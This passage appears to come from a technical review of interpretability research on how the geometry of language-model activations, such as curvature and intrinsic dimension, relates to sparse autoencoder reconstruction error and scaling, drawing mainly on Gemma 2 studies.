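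Their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B had 64 to 256 active latents. For each concept, they picked atoms one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the concept's linear dimension before it levelled off, which is a sign of dilution. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some latents that activated only for years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

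These SAEs have low reconstruction error, but examining one latent, such as a latent for years ending in 7, would reveal a real pattern but little about the curve of years. SAEs can also divide the same curve among their latents in many equally good ways. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the individual atoms matched poorly, but the coordinates that the SAEs gave to points on a given concept manifold agreed closely. Part of the known instability of SAE dictionaries may therefore be harmless.

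### Putting the pieces back together

If a concept is spread over many atoms, researchers could try to find the whole group afterwards. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because atoms that span a space together may be perpendicular, and so may atoms on distant parts of the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents switch on together. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

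$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

The numbers h_i account for how often each latent is active. The coupling J_ij describes the direct link between latents i and j, controlling for all the others. Capture should give positive couplings because the latents are active together, and shattering should give negative ones because one latent's activity rules out another's. An algorithm then looks for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

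On Llama 3.1 8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The comparison with other methods covered only the top three latents for each of three concepts. The Ising couplings separated these concepts clearly, and a simple count of how often latents are active together worked about as well. The directions of the atoms did not separate them clearly. Dilution remains a problem because it mixes positive and negative couplings, and the researchers describe the method as a workaround.

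### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build the groups into the dictionary from the start. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the atoms into blocks of equal size. If D_g holds the atoms of block g and z_g the coefficients on them, the reconstruction is

$$\hat h=\sum_{g\ \text{active}} z_g D_g.$$

The simplest version keeps the k blocks with the longest coefficient vectors active and sets the rest to zero. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The length of a block's coefficient vector z_g shows whether its concept is present, and the individual coefficients give the position on the concept's manifold.

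On artificial sums of known manifolds, single blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of the manifolds they matched, close to the achievable 99%, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE. Some of that gap may come from comparing a whole block with a single atom, since one direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle and a third of a sphere's. The artificial data also have exactly the structure that the blocks assume. But the published versions of SMIXAE and MFA, two earlier methods that go beyond single directions, broke up or collapsed the manifolds, so larger units alone are not enough.

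The results on real networks are more persuasive, though they come from image models. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that describing the activations took less total information with blocks than with single atoms. Concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, they found that a well-known family of neurons that detect curved edges all read from one continuous manifold. They also steered the image generator SDXL by moving along manifolds found with the blocks.

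A block encloses a curve in a low-dimensional flat space rather than following it. The curvature of a concept then matters only through the number of linear dimensions the curve takes up, such as two for a circle and six for the counting curve. If a concept curves through many more dimensions than that, a small block will miss part of it, and a large block will use extra coefficients on every simpler concept.

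*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses labels to look for one concept at a time. An ordinary linear probe is trained to predict a quantity the researcher chose in advance, such as a date. The paper's Manifold Probe learns which functions of the label the activations represent linearly, while also fitting the regression that predicts those functions from the activations. In Llama 2 7B, it found manifolds for time and space, each with an interpretable set of these functions. Because it needs labelled examples, the Manifold Probe, unlike the Ising method, can't discover a concept that researchers didn't already suspect was there.

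## Does a layer's geometry predict how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct it?

Researchers can study the circle of weekdays or the curve of character counts on its own, but an SAE's total error depends on everything the layer encodes. Zaher and colleagues therefore tested whether the geometry of a whole layer predicts how fast SAE error falls as the dictionary grows. They used the 844 residual-stream SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues had released for the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 312 for the 2B model and 532 for the 9B.

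A layer's geometry predicts reconstruction quality in both models, and curvature is the best single predictor. It is much less clear that curvature is the cause, because geometry and many other properties of the activations change smoothly from layer to layer.

### From 844 errors to 68 exponents

Zaher and colleagues measured geometry on one part of C4, a large collection of web pages. They measured reconstruction error on other C4 text in the main analysis and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in later checks. On both collections, the error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle of the network, dips, and then jumps in the last few layers. SAEs with more active latents have lower errors at every depth, but their errors follow the same pattern across layers.

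NMSE divides by the squared length of the activation, so a few very short activations can dominate an average. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest 5% of per-token errors before averaging. As a check, they replaced NMSE with a measure that depends only on the angle between an activation and its reconstruction, and the regression scores changed by at most 0.03.

The released SAEs don't have the same sparsity at every layer, so the researchers interpolated between them to estimate the error at a common sparsity level, k. For each layer, they then fitted a single function of width and sparsity to the error, using Gao and colleagues' scaling law without its irreducible loss term. In this fit, the width exponent and the logarithm of the overall error level could each vary linearly with log k.

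Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, so the exponent at k = 50 is almost exactly the slope of the line between them on a logarithmic plot. The two values agree to within 0.01 at all 68 layers. In the 9B model, for example, the wider dictionary has eight times as many atoms, so a fall in error from 0.20 to 0.15 gives an exponent of log(0.20/0.15)/log 8, or 0.14.

The exponent is high at the first layer, falls to a low in the middle of the network, and rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through before dropping again. The peak is within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. The similarity is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one layer of one other model.

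### How well geometry predicts the exponent

For each model separately, Zaher and colleagues regressed the exponent on the logarithms of four measures: intrinsic dimension, multi-scale curvature, tangent variation and heterogeneity. They scored each regression by leaving out one layer, fitting the others, predicting the missing exponent, and repeating this for every layer. A leave-one-out R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the errors are as large as the exponent's own variation around its average, and negative values are worse than that. At k = 50 the scores were:

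| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of the other layers) | −0.082 | −0.049 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.816 | 0.738 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.976 | 0.869 |
| Tangent variation | 0.880 | 0.793 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| All four measures | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Layers with higher curvature have lower exponents, as the geometric account predicts. Each of the four measures predicts the exponent well on its own because they tend to change together. Adding the other three to curvature therefore gives the regression little new information but more coefficients to estimate, which makes its predictions slightly worse in the 2B model and noticeably worse in the 9B model.

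A rough calculation from the published fit statistics converts these scores to errors in the exponent. Curvature typically predicts a left-out layer's exponent to within about 0.014 in the 2B model and 0.038 in the 9B model, compared with standard deviations across layers of about 0.09 and 0.10. Combined with the narrower dictionary's error, the predicted exponent could give the wider dictionary's error to within about 2% in the 2B model and 8% in the 9B model.

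The same calculation suggests that layer 0, the first layer, accounts for about half of the exponent's variance in the 9B model. The high R² doesn't seem to be due to this extreme layer alone, because curvature by itself still explained 95% of the variance in the layers used for the fit when a later analysis excluded layer 0.

When Zaher and colleagues resampled the layers 2,000 times, one of the two curvature measures was still the best single predictor in 99% of samples for the 2B model and 95% for the 9B model. Multi-scale curvature remained the best predictor at every sparsity k they tested from 16 to 75, although its score in the 9B model fell from 0.92 to 0.85 as k increased.

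A layer with a high exponent could still have a large error, because the exponent only describes improvement. The researchers also predicted each SAE's error directly from its width, sparsity and all four geometric measures. The leave-one-out R² was 0.90 for the 2B model and 0.93 for the 9B model. Width and sparsity must account for part of these scores, since they strongly affect the error at any layer.

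### From one model to the other

A regression fitted to one Gemma model works almost as well on the other. Zaher and colleagues fitted the coefficients on one model, applied them to the other model's geometry without any readjustment, and compared the result with the best fit that the same measures could achieve on the second model:

| Fitted on → tested on | Predictor | R² on the new model | Best possible R² |
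|---|---|---|---|
| 2B → 9B | Curvature | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| 2B → 9B | Dimension and curvature | 0.933 | 0.935 |
| 9B → 2B | Curvature | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| 9B → 2B | Dimension and curvature | 0.985 | 0.988 |

The relationship therefore holds at more than one network size. But the two models belong to the same family, and one team trained all their SAEs with the same method. The exponents also change in similar ways from input to output in both models, so a curve fitted to relative depth in one might transfer well to the other too. The published transfer tests don't include such a curve, so it's unclear how much better geometry predicts the exponents than depth alone.

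### Is it geometry or depth?

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. The exponents of adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model. Predicting the exponent of a single left-out layer is therefore an easy test, because averaging the exponents of the layers on either side would give a good prediction without any knowledge of geometry.

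Depth also fits the exponents better than geometry does. A cubic spline (a flexible smooth curve) with depth as its only input explains 99% of the variance in both models.

In the November 2026 version, Zaher and colleagues report a harder test. They divided the layers into four consecutive blocks (six or seven layers each in the 2B model) and predicted the reconstruction errors in each block from the other three, leaving out the layers immediately next to the predicted block. They measured the errors on WikiText-103. The test excludes layer 0 of the 9B model because a data filter had removed that layer's wider dictionary.

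| Predictor | 2B, R² of the fit | 2B, block held out | 9B, R² of the fit | 9B, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | 0.47 | −1.05 | 0.40 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

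The depth curves predict very poorly here, but dimension and curvature together still predict most of the variation. Dimension matters more than it appeared to from the leave-one-out scores. Adding it to curvature raises the score from 0.59 to 0.83 in the 2B model and from 0.78 to 0.96 in the 9B model.

This test puts depth at a disadvantage, though. If the missing block is at one end of the network, a depth curve has to extrapolate, and polynomials often extrapolate very badly. (A quartic curve scored −17.70 in the 2B model.) Geometry often avoids this problem because curvature levels off after the early layers and dimension falls again after its peak, so a missing block may contain values similar to those the regression was fitted on. Any other property with a similar profile would have the same advantage. The block test is good evidence that geometry predicts better than simple functions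 of depth, but it doesn't show whether some other property of the activations would predict just as well.

Using four blocks also makes the scores noisy, so differences of a few hundredths are probably meaningless. With dimension and curvature as predictors, the 9B score rose from 0.91 to 0.96 when the researchers discarded the neighbouring layers, even though this left less data to fit.

To separate geometry from depth, Zaher and colleagues also fitted the depth spline and tried to predict its residuals (the differences between each layer's actual and fitted exponents) from geometry. They then tried to predict the residuals of the geometry fit from depth. Neither predicted the other's residuals on held-out blocks in either model. The spline had left only 1.5% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 0.8% in the 9B model, and much of that was probably measurement error, because each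 exponent is a slope estimated from two widths.

The most convincing evidence would be a layer whose geometry is unusual for its depth and whose exponent is unusual in the matching direction, but no such layer has been found yet. In the Gemma data, geometry and exponent both change smoothly with depth and their profiles agree. This is weaker evidence, because many things can produce a smooth profile.

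To test how easily this agreement could arise by chance, the researchers shifted the exponents along the network by one layer, then two, and so on, wrapping those at the end back to the beginning. This keeps the profile smooth but breaks its alignment with the geometry. The unshifted exponents matched the geometry better than every shifted version, which gives p = 0.038 for the 2B model and p = 0.024 for the 9B model.

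These p-values are the smallest the sliding test can give, however strong the relationship is. A profile of 26 layers has only 26 possible alignments, so if the true one ranks first, p = 1/26, or 0.038. For the 41 layers of the 9B model, the minimum is 1/41, or 0.024. A second test, which assigned geometry to layers at random, gave p-values of 0.01 or less, but random assignment destroys the smoothness of the profiles, which makes low p-values too easy to get. The two sliding tests are also not fully independent, because the models have such similar profiles.

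Measurement error in the exponents is a smaller concern. Switching from WikiText-103 to C4 typically changed an exponent by only 0.003 to 0.0045. The held-out score for dimension and curvature, this time calculated without dropping the layers next to each block, fell from 0.86 to 0.78 in the 2B model and from 0.91 to 0.87 in the 9B model. The coefficient on curvature was negative on both texts and at every sparsity tested.

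### How a floor flattens the fitted slope

Curvature predicts the Gemma exponents better than dimension does. This is surprising because, in covering theory, dimension controls how fast the error falls, while curvature raises the whole error curve by about the same factor. Zaher and colleagues suggest this happens because they fitted the exponents without an error floor.

Suppose that two layers have the same reducible error, which falls with an exponent of 0.4, from 0.100 at 16,384 atoms to 0.057 at 65,536. One layer has a floor of 0.05, so its total error falls from 0.150 to 0.107, and a power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.24. The other has a floor of 0.15, so its total error falls from 0.250 to 0.207, and the fitted exponent is 0.13. An analyst with only these two widths per layer would conclude that the second layer scales about half as fast, even though widening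 the dictionary removes the same amount of error in both.

The general formula is

$$\alpha_{\text{fitted}}=\alpha-\frac{1}{\log(n_2/n_1)}\,\log\frac{1+B/R_2}{1+B/R_1},$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the two widths, B is the floor, and R₁ and R₂ are the reducible errors at those widths. The fraction B/R is larger at the wider dictionary, so the correction always lowers the fitted exponent. It depends on the size of the floor relative to the reducible error. Multiplying both by ten changes nothing.

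The three 2B layers with more than two widths show a very similar pattern. The exponent stays between 0.38 and 0.40 when Zaher and colleagues include a floor in the fit, but falls from 0.23 to 0.12 across the layers when they don't. By the formula above, the floor would have to make up about 35% of the error at 16,384 atoms in the layer with the highest fitted exponent, and about 63% in the layer with the lowest.

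If these fits are right, the reducible error falls at nearly the same rate in all three layers, and the exponent fitted without a floor mostly reflects the floor's size. Zaher and colleagues propose that geometry lowers the exponent both by slowing the fall of the reducible error and by raising the floor, but only the second effect is clearly visible in these three layers. The main regressions would then mostly show what predicts the floor's share of the error, so their strong results for curvature would not contradict covering theory's account of how fast the reducible error falls.

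### The six fitted floors

Estimating a floor requires at least three widths, which only six layers have: layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each layer, Zaher and colleagues fitted a single six-parameter surface to the errors at nine sparsity levels between 16 and 192.

In each model, layers with higher intrinsic dimension also have higher curvature and higher floors, as the geometric account predicts. This order also holds at sparsities of 32, 64 and 75.

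The evidence is weak because it covers only three layers per model. Three layers can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the predicted one with probability 1/6 in one model and 1/36 in both. The other sparsities add little because their floors come from the same fitted surfaces. Since dimension and curvature rank the layers identically, the floors can't show which of them matters.

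The fits are also fragile. Four of the six layers have dictionaries of only three widths. At a single sparsity, the floor formula has three unknowns, so it can fit most sets of three steadily falling errors exactly. Sharing parameters across sparsities constrains the fitted surface, but the estimated floor still depends heavily on the widest dictionary, and undertraining that dictionary could create an apparent floor.

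Before fitting, the researchers also filtered out points that no scaling law of this form could produce. They removed only 19 of the 212 combinations of layer, width and sparsity, but most were at the two largest widths, which have the most influence on the result. Some of the removed points had a higher error than a narrower dictionary, which is a reasonable sign of poor training. But the filters also removed widths at which the error had begun to fall faster, which would be evidence against a floor.

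Compared with three alternatives, a formula with an error floor scored best at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. One alternative was a sum of two power laws, in which part of the error falls quickly, another part falls slowly, and no part is permanent. That formula has more parameters, so it will tend to score worse when there are few dictionary widths to fit, even if it is true. The six curves seem to flatten over the range of available widths, but these SAEs can't show whether they would stay flat beyond it.

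### Artificial surfaces with known geometry

Because dimension and curvature change together in Gemma, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in which they could set each one independently. A point on a surface has d coordinates, z, each drawn at random between −1 and 1, and its position in a 128-dimensional space is

$$x(z)=Uz+\frac{a}{\sqrt{256}}\sum_{j=1}^{256}v_j\cos(w_j\cdot z+\varphi_j).$$

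The matrix U places the coordinates in a flat d-dimensional subspace. The sum then bends this patch by adding 256 waves, each of which moves points back and forth along a random direction v_j. The vectors w_j and offsets φ_j are also random. The number a sets the height of the waves, so a = 0 leaves the surface flat.

The dimension d ranged from 4 to 16. The amplitude a ranged from about 0.3 to 5, except on 13 surfaces that the researchers left flat. For each surface they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096 atoms. Every training step used new points, so the SAEs could not memorise a fixed sample. The same stopping rule applied at every width. This setup removes the uneven training that complicates the Gemma results.

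They recorded the slope of the error curve, again without a floor, and the error at 4,096 atoms. The regressions cover the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 latents can in principle span both the tangent directions and the directions of bending on simpler ones. The values of R² were:

| Quantity predicted | Dimension alone | Amplitude alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
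| Error at 4,096 atoms | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The paper's clearest result is that a surface's dimension mainly determines how fast the error falls as the SAE gets wider, while the amplitude of its bending mainly determines how much error there is at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed all 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly, with an NMSE below 0.00002. On the most gently curved surfaces (amplitude below 0.4), the error was between 0.0006 and 0.004, at least 30 times as large.

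Covering theory predicts this pattern even without an error floor. Zaher and colleagues call the error at 4,096 atoms a proxy for the floor, but they say it is not an estimate of the error with unlimited atoms.

The artificial surfaces also fail to reproduce the main Gemma finding. Curvature was the best predictor of the slope in Gemma, but on these surfaces it explains only 9% of the slope's variation on its own. The floor formula suggests this is because almost all of the error on these surfaces comes from bending, so a larger amplitude raises the reducible error and the floor together and leaves their ratio about the same. For curvature to flatten the slopes in Gemma, it would have to raise the floor relative to the reducible error. The experiment doesn't show that curvature can do this, but noise could, because it adds a nearly constant amount to the error at every width.

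Raising the amplitude of the waves increases linear dimension as well as curvature, because the waves push points in random directions throughout the 128-dimensional space and so spread more of the variance outside the original flat subspace. By a rough calculation from the formula, the waves supply about 1.5% of the variance on a ten-dimensional surface at the lowest amplitude and nearly 80% at the highest. A linear measure such as spectral entropy would therefore rise too. The experiment separates curvature from intrinsic dimension but not from linear dimension, and a high linear dimension could explain why 32 active latents leave a large error.

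The flat surfaces don't resolve this, because they all have 16 dimensions or fewer. A dictionary of 32 atoms, one for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis, can reconstruct such a surface exactly. A more useful control would be a flat cloud of points with many more dimensions than active latents, like Gao and colleagues' Gaussian vectors.

The regressions show that geometry can affect SAE error, but they use each surface's true dimension and amplitude, so they don't test whether TwoNN or multi-scale curvature would have measured that geometry correctly. The surfaces are also smooth and in one piece, whereas a layer of Gemma probably combines many concepts, each present in only some of the text.

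### Was curvature really the predictor?

Zaher and colleagues compared geometry only with functions of depth as predictors of the SAE exponents. The most important comparison they left out is with spectral entropy, which measures how evenly variance is spread across linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer found that spectral entropy closely follows dimension estimates from layer to layer, so it might predict the exponents too.

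A spectral baseline is especially relevant because multi-scale curvature, the best predictor in the study, can be high even for a flat activation cloud if TwoNN underestimates the cloud's dimension. Multi-scale curvature may therefore predict reconstruction partly because it reflects directions that TwoNN missed. SAEs with few active latents should reconstruct such a cloud poorly whether or not it is curved.

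The test would be easy to run, since the researchers have released their code and their regressions take minutes without a GPU. If spectral entropy matched the held-out scores of 0.83 and 0.96, there would be little reason to prefer an explanation based on curved surfaces. That explanation would be considerably stronger if spectral entropy failed as the depth curves did.

Another possibility is that the Gemma fits need no floor. An original, unpublished comparison of the exponents with the flat-patch rate of 4/d makes this plausible. At the six layers with fitted floors, the estimated dimension d ranges from about 15 to 26, so 4/d ranges from 0.27 to 0.15. The exponents fitted without a floor at the three 2B layers are only slightly lower, ranging from 0.23 to 0.12. The exponents fitted with a floor are 0.38 to 0.40, which would require a dimension of about 10, well below any of the estimates.

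On this reading, the error would keep falling slowly as the dictionary grew, and the apparent flattening at large widths would come from insufficient training. The agreement is weak evidence, because covering theory gives no exact formula for an SAE's exponent. This reading also can't explain why curvature predicts the exponents better than dimension does, unless the curvature measure partly estimates dimension. Still, the same slopes fit two very different explanations, and training SAEs of five or six widths to convergence at a few layers would help considerably in deciding between them.

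The exponent could also depend on factors besides the shape of the activations, such as how common different concepts are. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, concept frequencies can determine the exponent entirely. These frequencies may well change with depth, and the Gemma regressions don't control for them.

Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models, one type of SAE and the residual stream, so the relationship may differ for TopK SAEs or for the outputs of attention layers. They suggest testing Llama, Mistral and Qwen next. No independent group seems to have repeated the analysis by early December 2026.

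The closest related evidence comes from *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), which reports that making different local groups of representations easier to separate improved SAE reconstruction. Because the experiment changed the geometry directly, it is better evidence that the arrangement of activations affects SAE error than a correlation across layers would be. But separability is a different property from dimension or curvature, since two groups of points can move farther apart while each keeps the same shape.

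## Does geometry predict other kinds of compression and decomposition?

The Gemma regressions predict one kind of error in one family of models. If the geometry of activations determines how hard they are to describe, it should also help with other tasks, such as choosing how far to shrink a layer. Several studies have compared dimension with other measures of compression or performance, but few measure how compressible the activations themselves are.

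### Dimension and the prediction of text

A language model can compress text by using fewer bits to encode tokens it predicts well. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token, so an average of 4 bits per token means a perplexity of 16.

In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) tested whether texts that take fewer bits to encode also produce activations of lower dimension. They ran three OPT models on 28 datasets, including Wikipedia articles, tweets, film reviews, Java code and scrambled versions of some texts. For each dataset, they collected up to 50,000 last-token activations per layer and used the highest dimension estimate from any layer.

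Their main estimator, expected simplex skewness, estimates dimension from the directions between the centre of a small neighbourhood and its points. Random directions are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space but much less so in a low-dimensional one. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the datasets have the same order by dimension as by the other quantity.

| Quantity compared with intrinsic dimension | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B |
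|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average perplexity during fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Final perplexity | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The first row shows a moderate link between dimension and prediction. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni interpret the other two rows as evidence that a model adapts more easily to low-dimensional data. But a dataset with high perplexity before fine-tuning often still has high perplexity afterwards, so these correlations don't show that dimension predicts how much a model improves.

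Datasets with more distinct tokens also had higher dimensions (a correlation of 0.50), which fits Osman and colleagues' later finding about word choice. But vocabulary size had no positive correlation with perplexity, so it probably doesn't explain the result in the first row.

Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tried 12 estimators of intrinsic dimension, and nine gave sensible results. Nearest-neighbour methods predicted perplexity and fine-tuning best. PCA and Fisher separability, which measures how easily flat boundaries separate points, predicted them worst. They conclude that researchers need to go beyond PCA.

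That conclusion may be too broad, because their PCA rule counts only directions with more than a twentieth of the largest direction's variance. A single dominant direction could therefore make the estimate far too low. In the earlier Gaussian example, the rule would count only one of the cloud's 101 directions. Their Fisher separability method begins with a similar PCA step. Spectral entropy might have done better, but they didn't test it.

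### Dimension within a single text

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found a similar link within individual texts. They treated the representations of a passage's 1,024 tokens as one cloud of points and estimated its dimension with GRIDE. Across 2,244 passages and four models, passages with a higher dimension were harder to predict, and this correlation was already present in early layers.

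They explain the link at the output with a simple model. Suppose that a language model's predictions scatter evenly over all the ways to divide probability among D tokens. For large D, the average entropy of a prediction, measured with natural logarithms, is about

$$\log D-0.42.$$

If predictions scattered evenly, doubling D would add one bit of uncertainty. Real predictions don't scatter evenly, but in Llama 3 8B the log of the dimension of the token scores still had a correlation of 0.6 with average entropy.

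Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, studied 172,750 human and machine-written texts and reached a different conclusion. They estimated dimension from how each text's activations connect at different distances. After they accounted for text length, dimension and prediction loss were essentially uncorrelated. They point out that prediction entropy, unlike dimension, depends on which token vectors lie near an activation. For example, an activation close to the vectors of several synonyms gives an uncertain prediction whatever the shape of the cloud of activations.

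Length can't explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found, because all their passages were equally long. The two groups used different estimators and different kinds of text, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Studies also disagree about scrambled text. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling tokens raised the dimension, whereas the 2024 study by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that scrambling lowered it. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since they used every token in a passage and the earlier study used last tokens from many passages. But Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni also used last tokens, and scrambling raised their estimates too. The estimator, the neighbourhood size or perhaps the choice of texts must therefore account for some of the difference.

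Even a reliable link between geometry and perplexity would be only indirect evidence about SAEs. Perplexity measures how many bits it takes to encode the text, while NMSE measures how well an SAE's dictionary rebuilds the activations. A predictable text could still produce activations that are hard to rebuild.

### Recovering a causal subspace with a few latents

Researchers sometimes need only the part of an activation that controls one variable, such as the chosen answer to a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace for that variable. Copying the coordinates in this subspace from one prompt's activation to another's should change the model's answer as if the variable had changed.

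The ICML 2026 abstract *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* examines whether a small set of SAE latents can have the same effect as a DAS subspace. It uses two statistics of the SAE's decoder to predict the share of the effect that the latents recover at sites in Gemma and Qwen models. The leave-one-out R² is 0.89, or 0.80 when the test leaves out a whole model at a time. Model size alone gives an R² of −2.00, so its squared errors are three times as large as those from always guessing the average.

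One of the two statistics is the cosine similarity between the DAS subspace and the subspace of the K best-matching atoms. The other is the stable rank of the decoder matrix. If σ_i are the matrix's singular values, in decreasing order, the usual formula is

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A dictionary that spreads equally over 1,000 directions has a stable rank of 1,000. If one direction accounts for half of the total, the stable rank is 2.

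Both statistics describe the dictionary rather than the dimension or curvature of the activation cloud, so the result doesn't test the explanation that Zaher and colleagues propose for SAE error. The high R² is also partly expected, because atoms that nearly span the right subspace should be able to reproduce most of its effect. The statistics could still be useful as a low-compute check before training anything.

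High recovery also doesn't guarantee that the method chose meaningful latents. On RAVEL, a benchmark about facts, randomly chosen latents could do as well as the selected ones. A companion abstract, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, reports that the method found the correct latents in artificial data with correlated distractors. In real models, the selected latents beat random ones on some multiple-choice tasks. At one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a working subspace, but a small set of latents could not reproduce its effect.

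Reconstruction error can also miss differences that matter for interpretation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs to minimise squared error and to preserve what linear readouts can extract from the activations. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion of those readouts by about 11% at the same reconstruction quality. Two SAEs with equal NMSE can therefore differ in how much usable information they keep, and a geometric measure that predicted NMSE perfectly would not predict this difference.

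### Do wider dictionaries find more that affects the output?

As an SAE's dictionary grows, most of the new latents could represent details that hardly affect the model's predictions. To test this, Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared the number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 with the number whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold, at increasing dictionary sizes. They estimated each effect from gradients, which takes much less compute than changing latents one at a time.

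SAEs of seven widths, with roughly equal sparsity, were compared at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A 64-fold increase in width multiplied the number of firing latents by 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number with a substantial effect rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, so most of the additional firing latents had little individual effect on the output.

This gap depends on several choices. When Sarkar and Deka used the standard Gemma Scope SAEs, whose sparsity varies with width, the causal count rose 88-fold, which they attribute to more latents firing per token. With the matched SAEs and a tenth of the original threshold, the causal count rose 21-fold, more than the number of firing latents did, and the test failed its preregistered criterion. An appendix reports 4.0- to 4.7-fold increases for thresholds from 0.25 to 4 times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold increase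 in the main text at 0.3 times the original.

Sarkar and Deka also try to estimate how many directions in the activation space affect the output. They average the matrix JᵀJ over inputs, where J holds the rates at which token scores change with the activation's coordinates. They define the causal dimension as e to the power of the spectral entropy of the averaged matrix's eigenvalues. This dimension is 1 if only one direction matters and 2,304 if all the directions in Gemma 2 2B matter equally. They got about 1,990 by fitting a saturating curve to the latent counts instead of computing J for every input. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 545 to 5,130 that extends past the maximum possible value of 2,304.

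An estimate near 2,000 would be consistent with an intrinsic dimension of about 20, because activations can vary in different directions in different contexts, and nearly every direction could affect the output in some context.

The study doesn't establish whether the directions with the most variance also matter most to the output, because it counts latents, and several latents can share a direction. In an artificial test with 50 known causal directions, none of the SAEs' latents was close enough to any of them to count as a match. A more direct test would shift activations equally along each principal direction and compare the change in the output with that direction's variance.

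### Generalisation and similarity to the brain

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues linked low dimension to accuracy in image classifiers, and Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues studied how networks expand and compress the dimension of their representations. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to comparisons with the human brain.

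One study gave image models the same photographs that people had viewed during brain scans. For each model, it reduced the activations to 300 principal components, then trained a linear regression to predict the response of each small region of the brain. Models with lower local dimension predicted the brain responses better. These models were also more accurate on ImageNet, and their activations were easier to predict from those of the most accurate model.

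Yu and colleagues estimated dimension with the MLE at several neighbour counts, and small neighbourhoods gave the strongest correlations. The 1,000 nearest neighbours of one image also gave a more predictive estimate than 1,000 random images, so sample size alone doesn't explain the advantage. The overall pattern held in a wider set of 51 models from four architectures, though the correlations were somewhat weaker.

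Model size could explain both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy, without one causing the other. Among the main group of models, the log of the parameter count had a correlation of −0.76 with dimension and 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* also finds lower last-layer dimensions in better-performing Llama models, but describes dimension as only a weak proxy for generalisation.

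Good generalisation is different from compressibility. A network that mapped every photograph to the same point would have zero-dimensional activations that could be compressed perfectly, but it would classify no better than chance. A classifier that kept background details could be as accurate as one that discarded them, but its activations would be harder to reconstruct. These studies also compare whole networks, while the Gemma regressions compare layers within a network, so a correlation in one setting may not hold in the other.

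### Choosing the size of a smaller model

Intrinsic dimension would be useful for compression if it showed how far each layer could shrink. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* proposes reducing the rank of a layer's weight matrix to about the layer's intrinsic dimension, and estimates that this could remove 50 to 90% of the parameters in the final layers with negligible loss. There is good reason to doubt this proposal.

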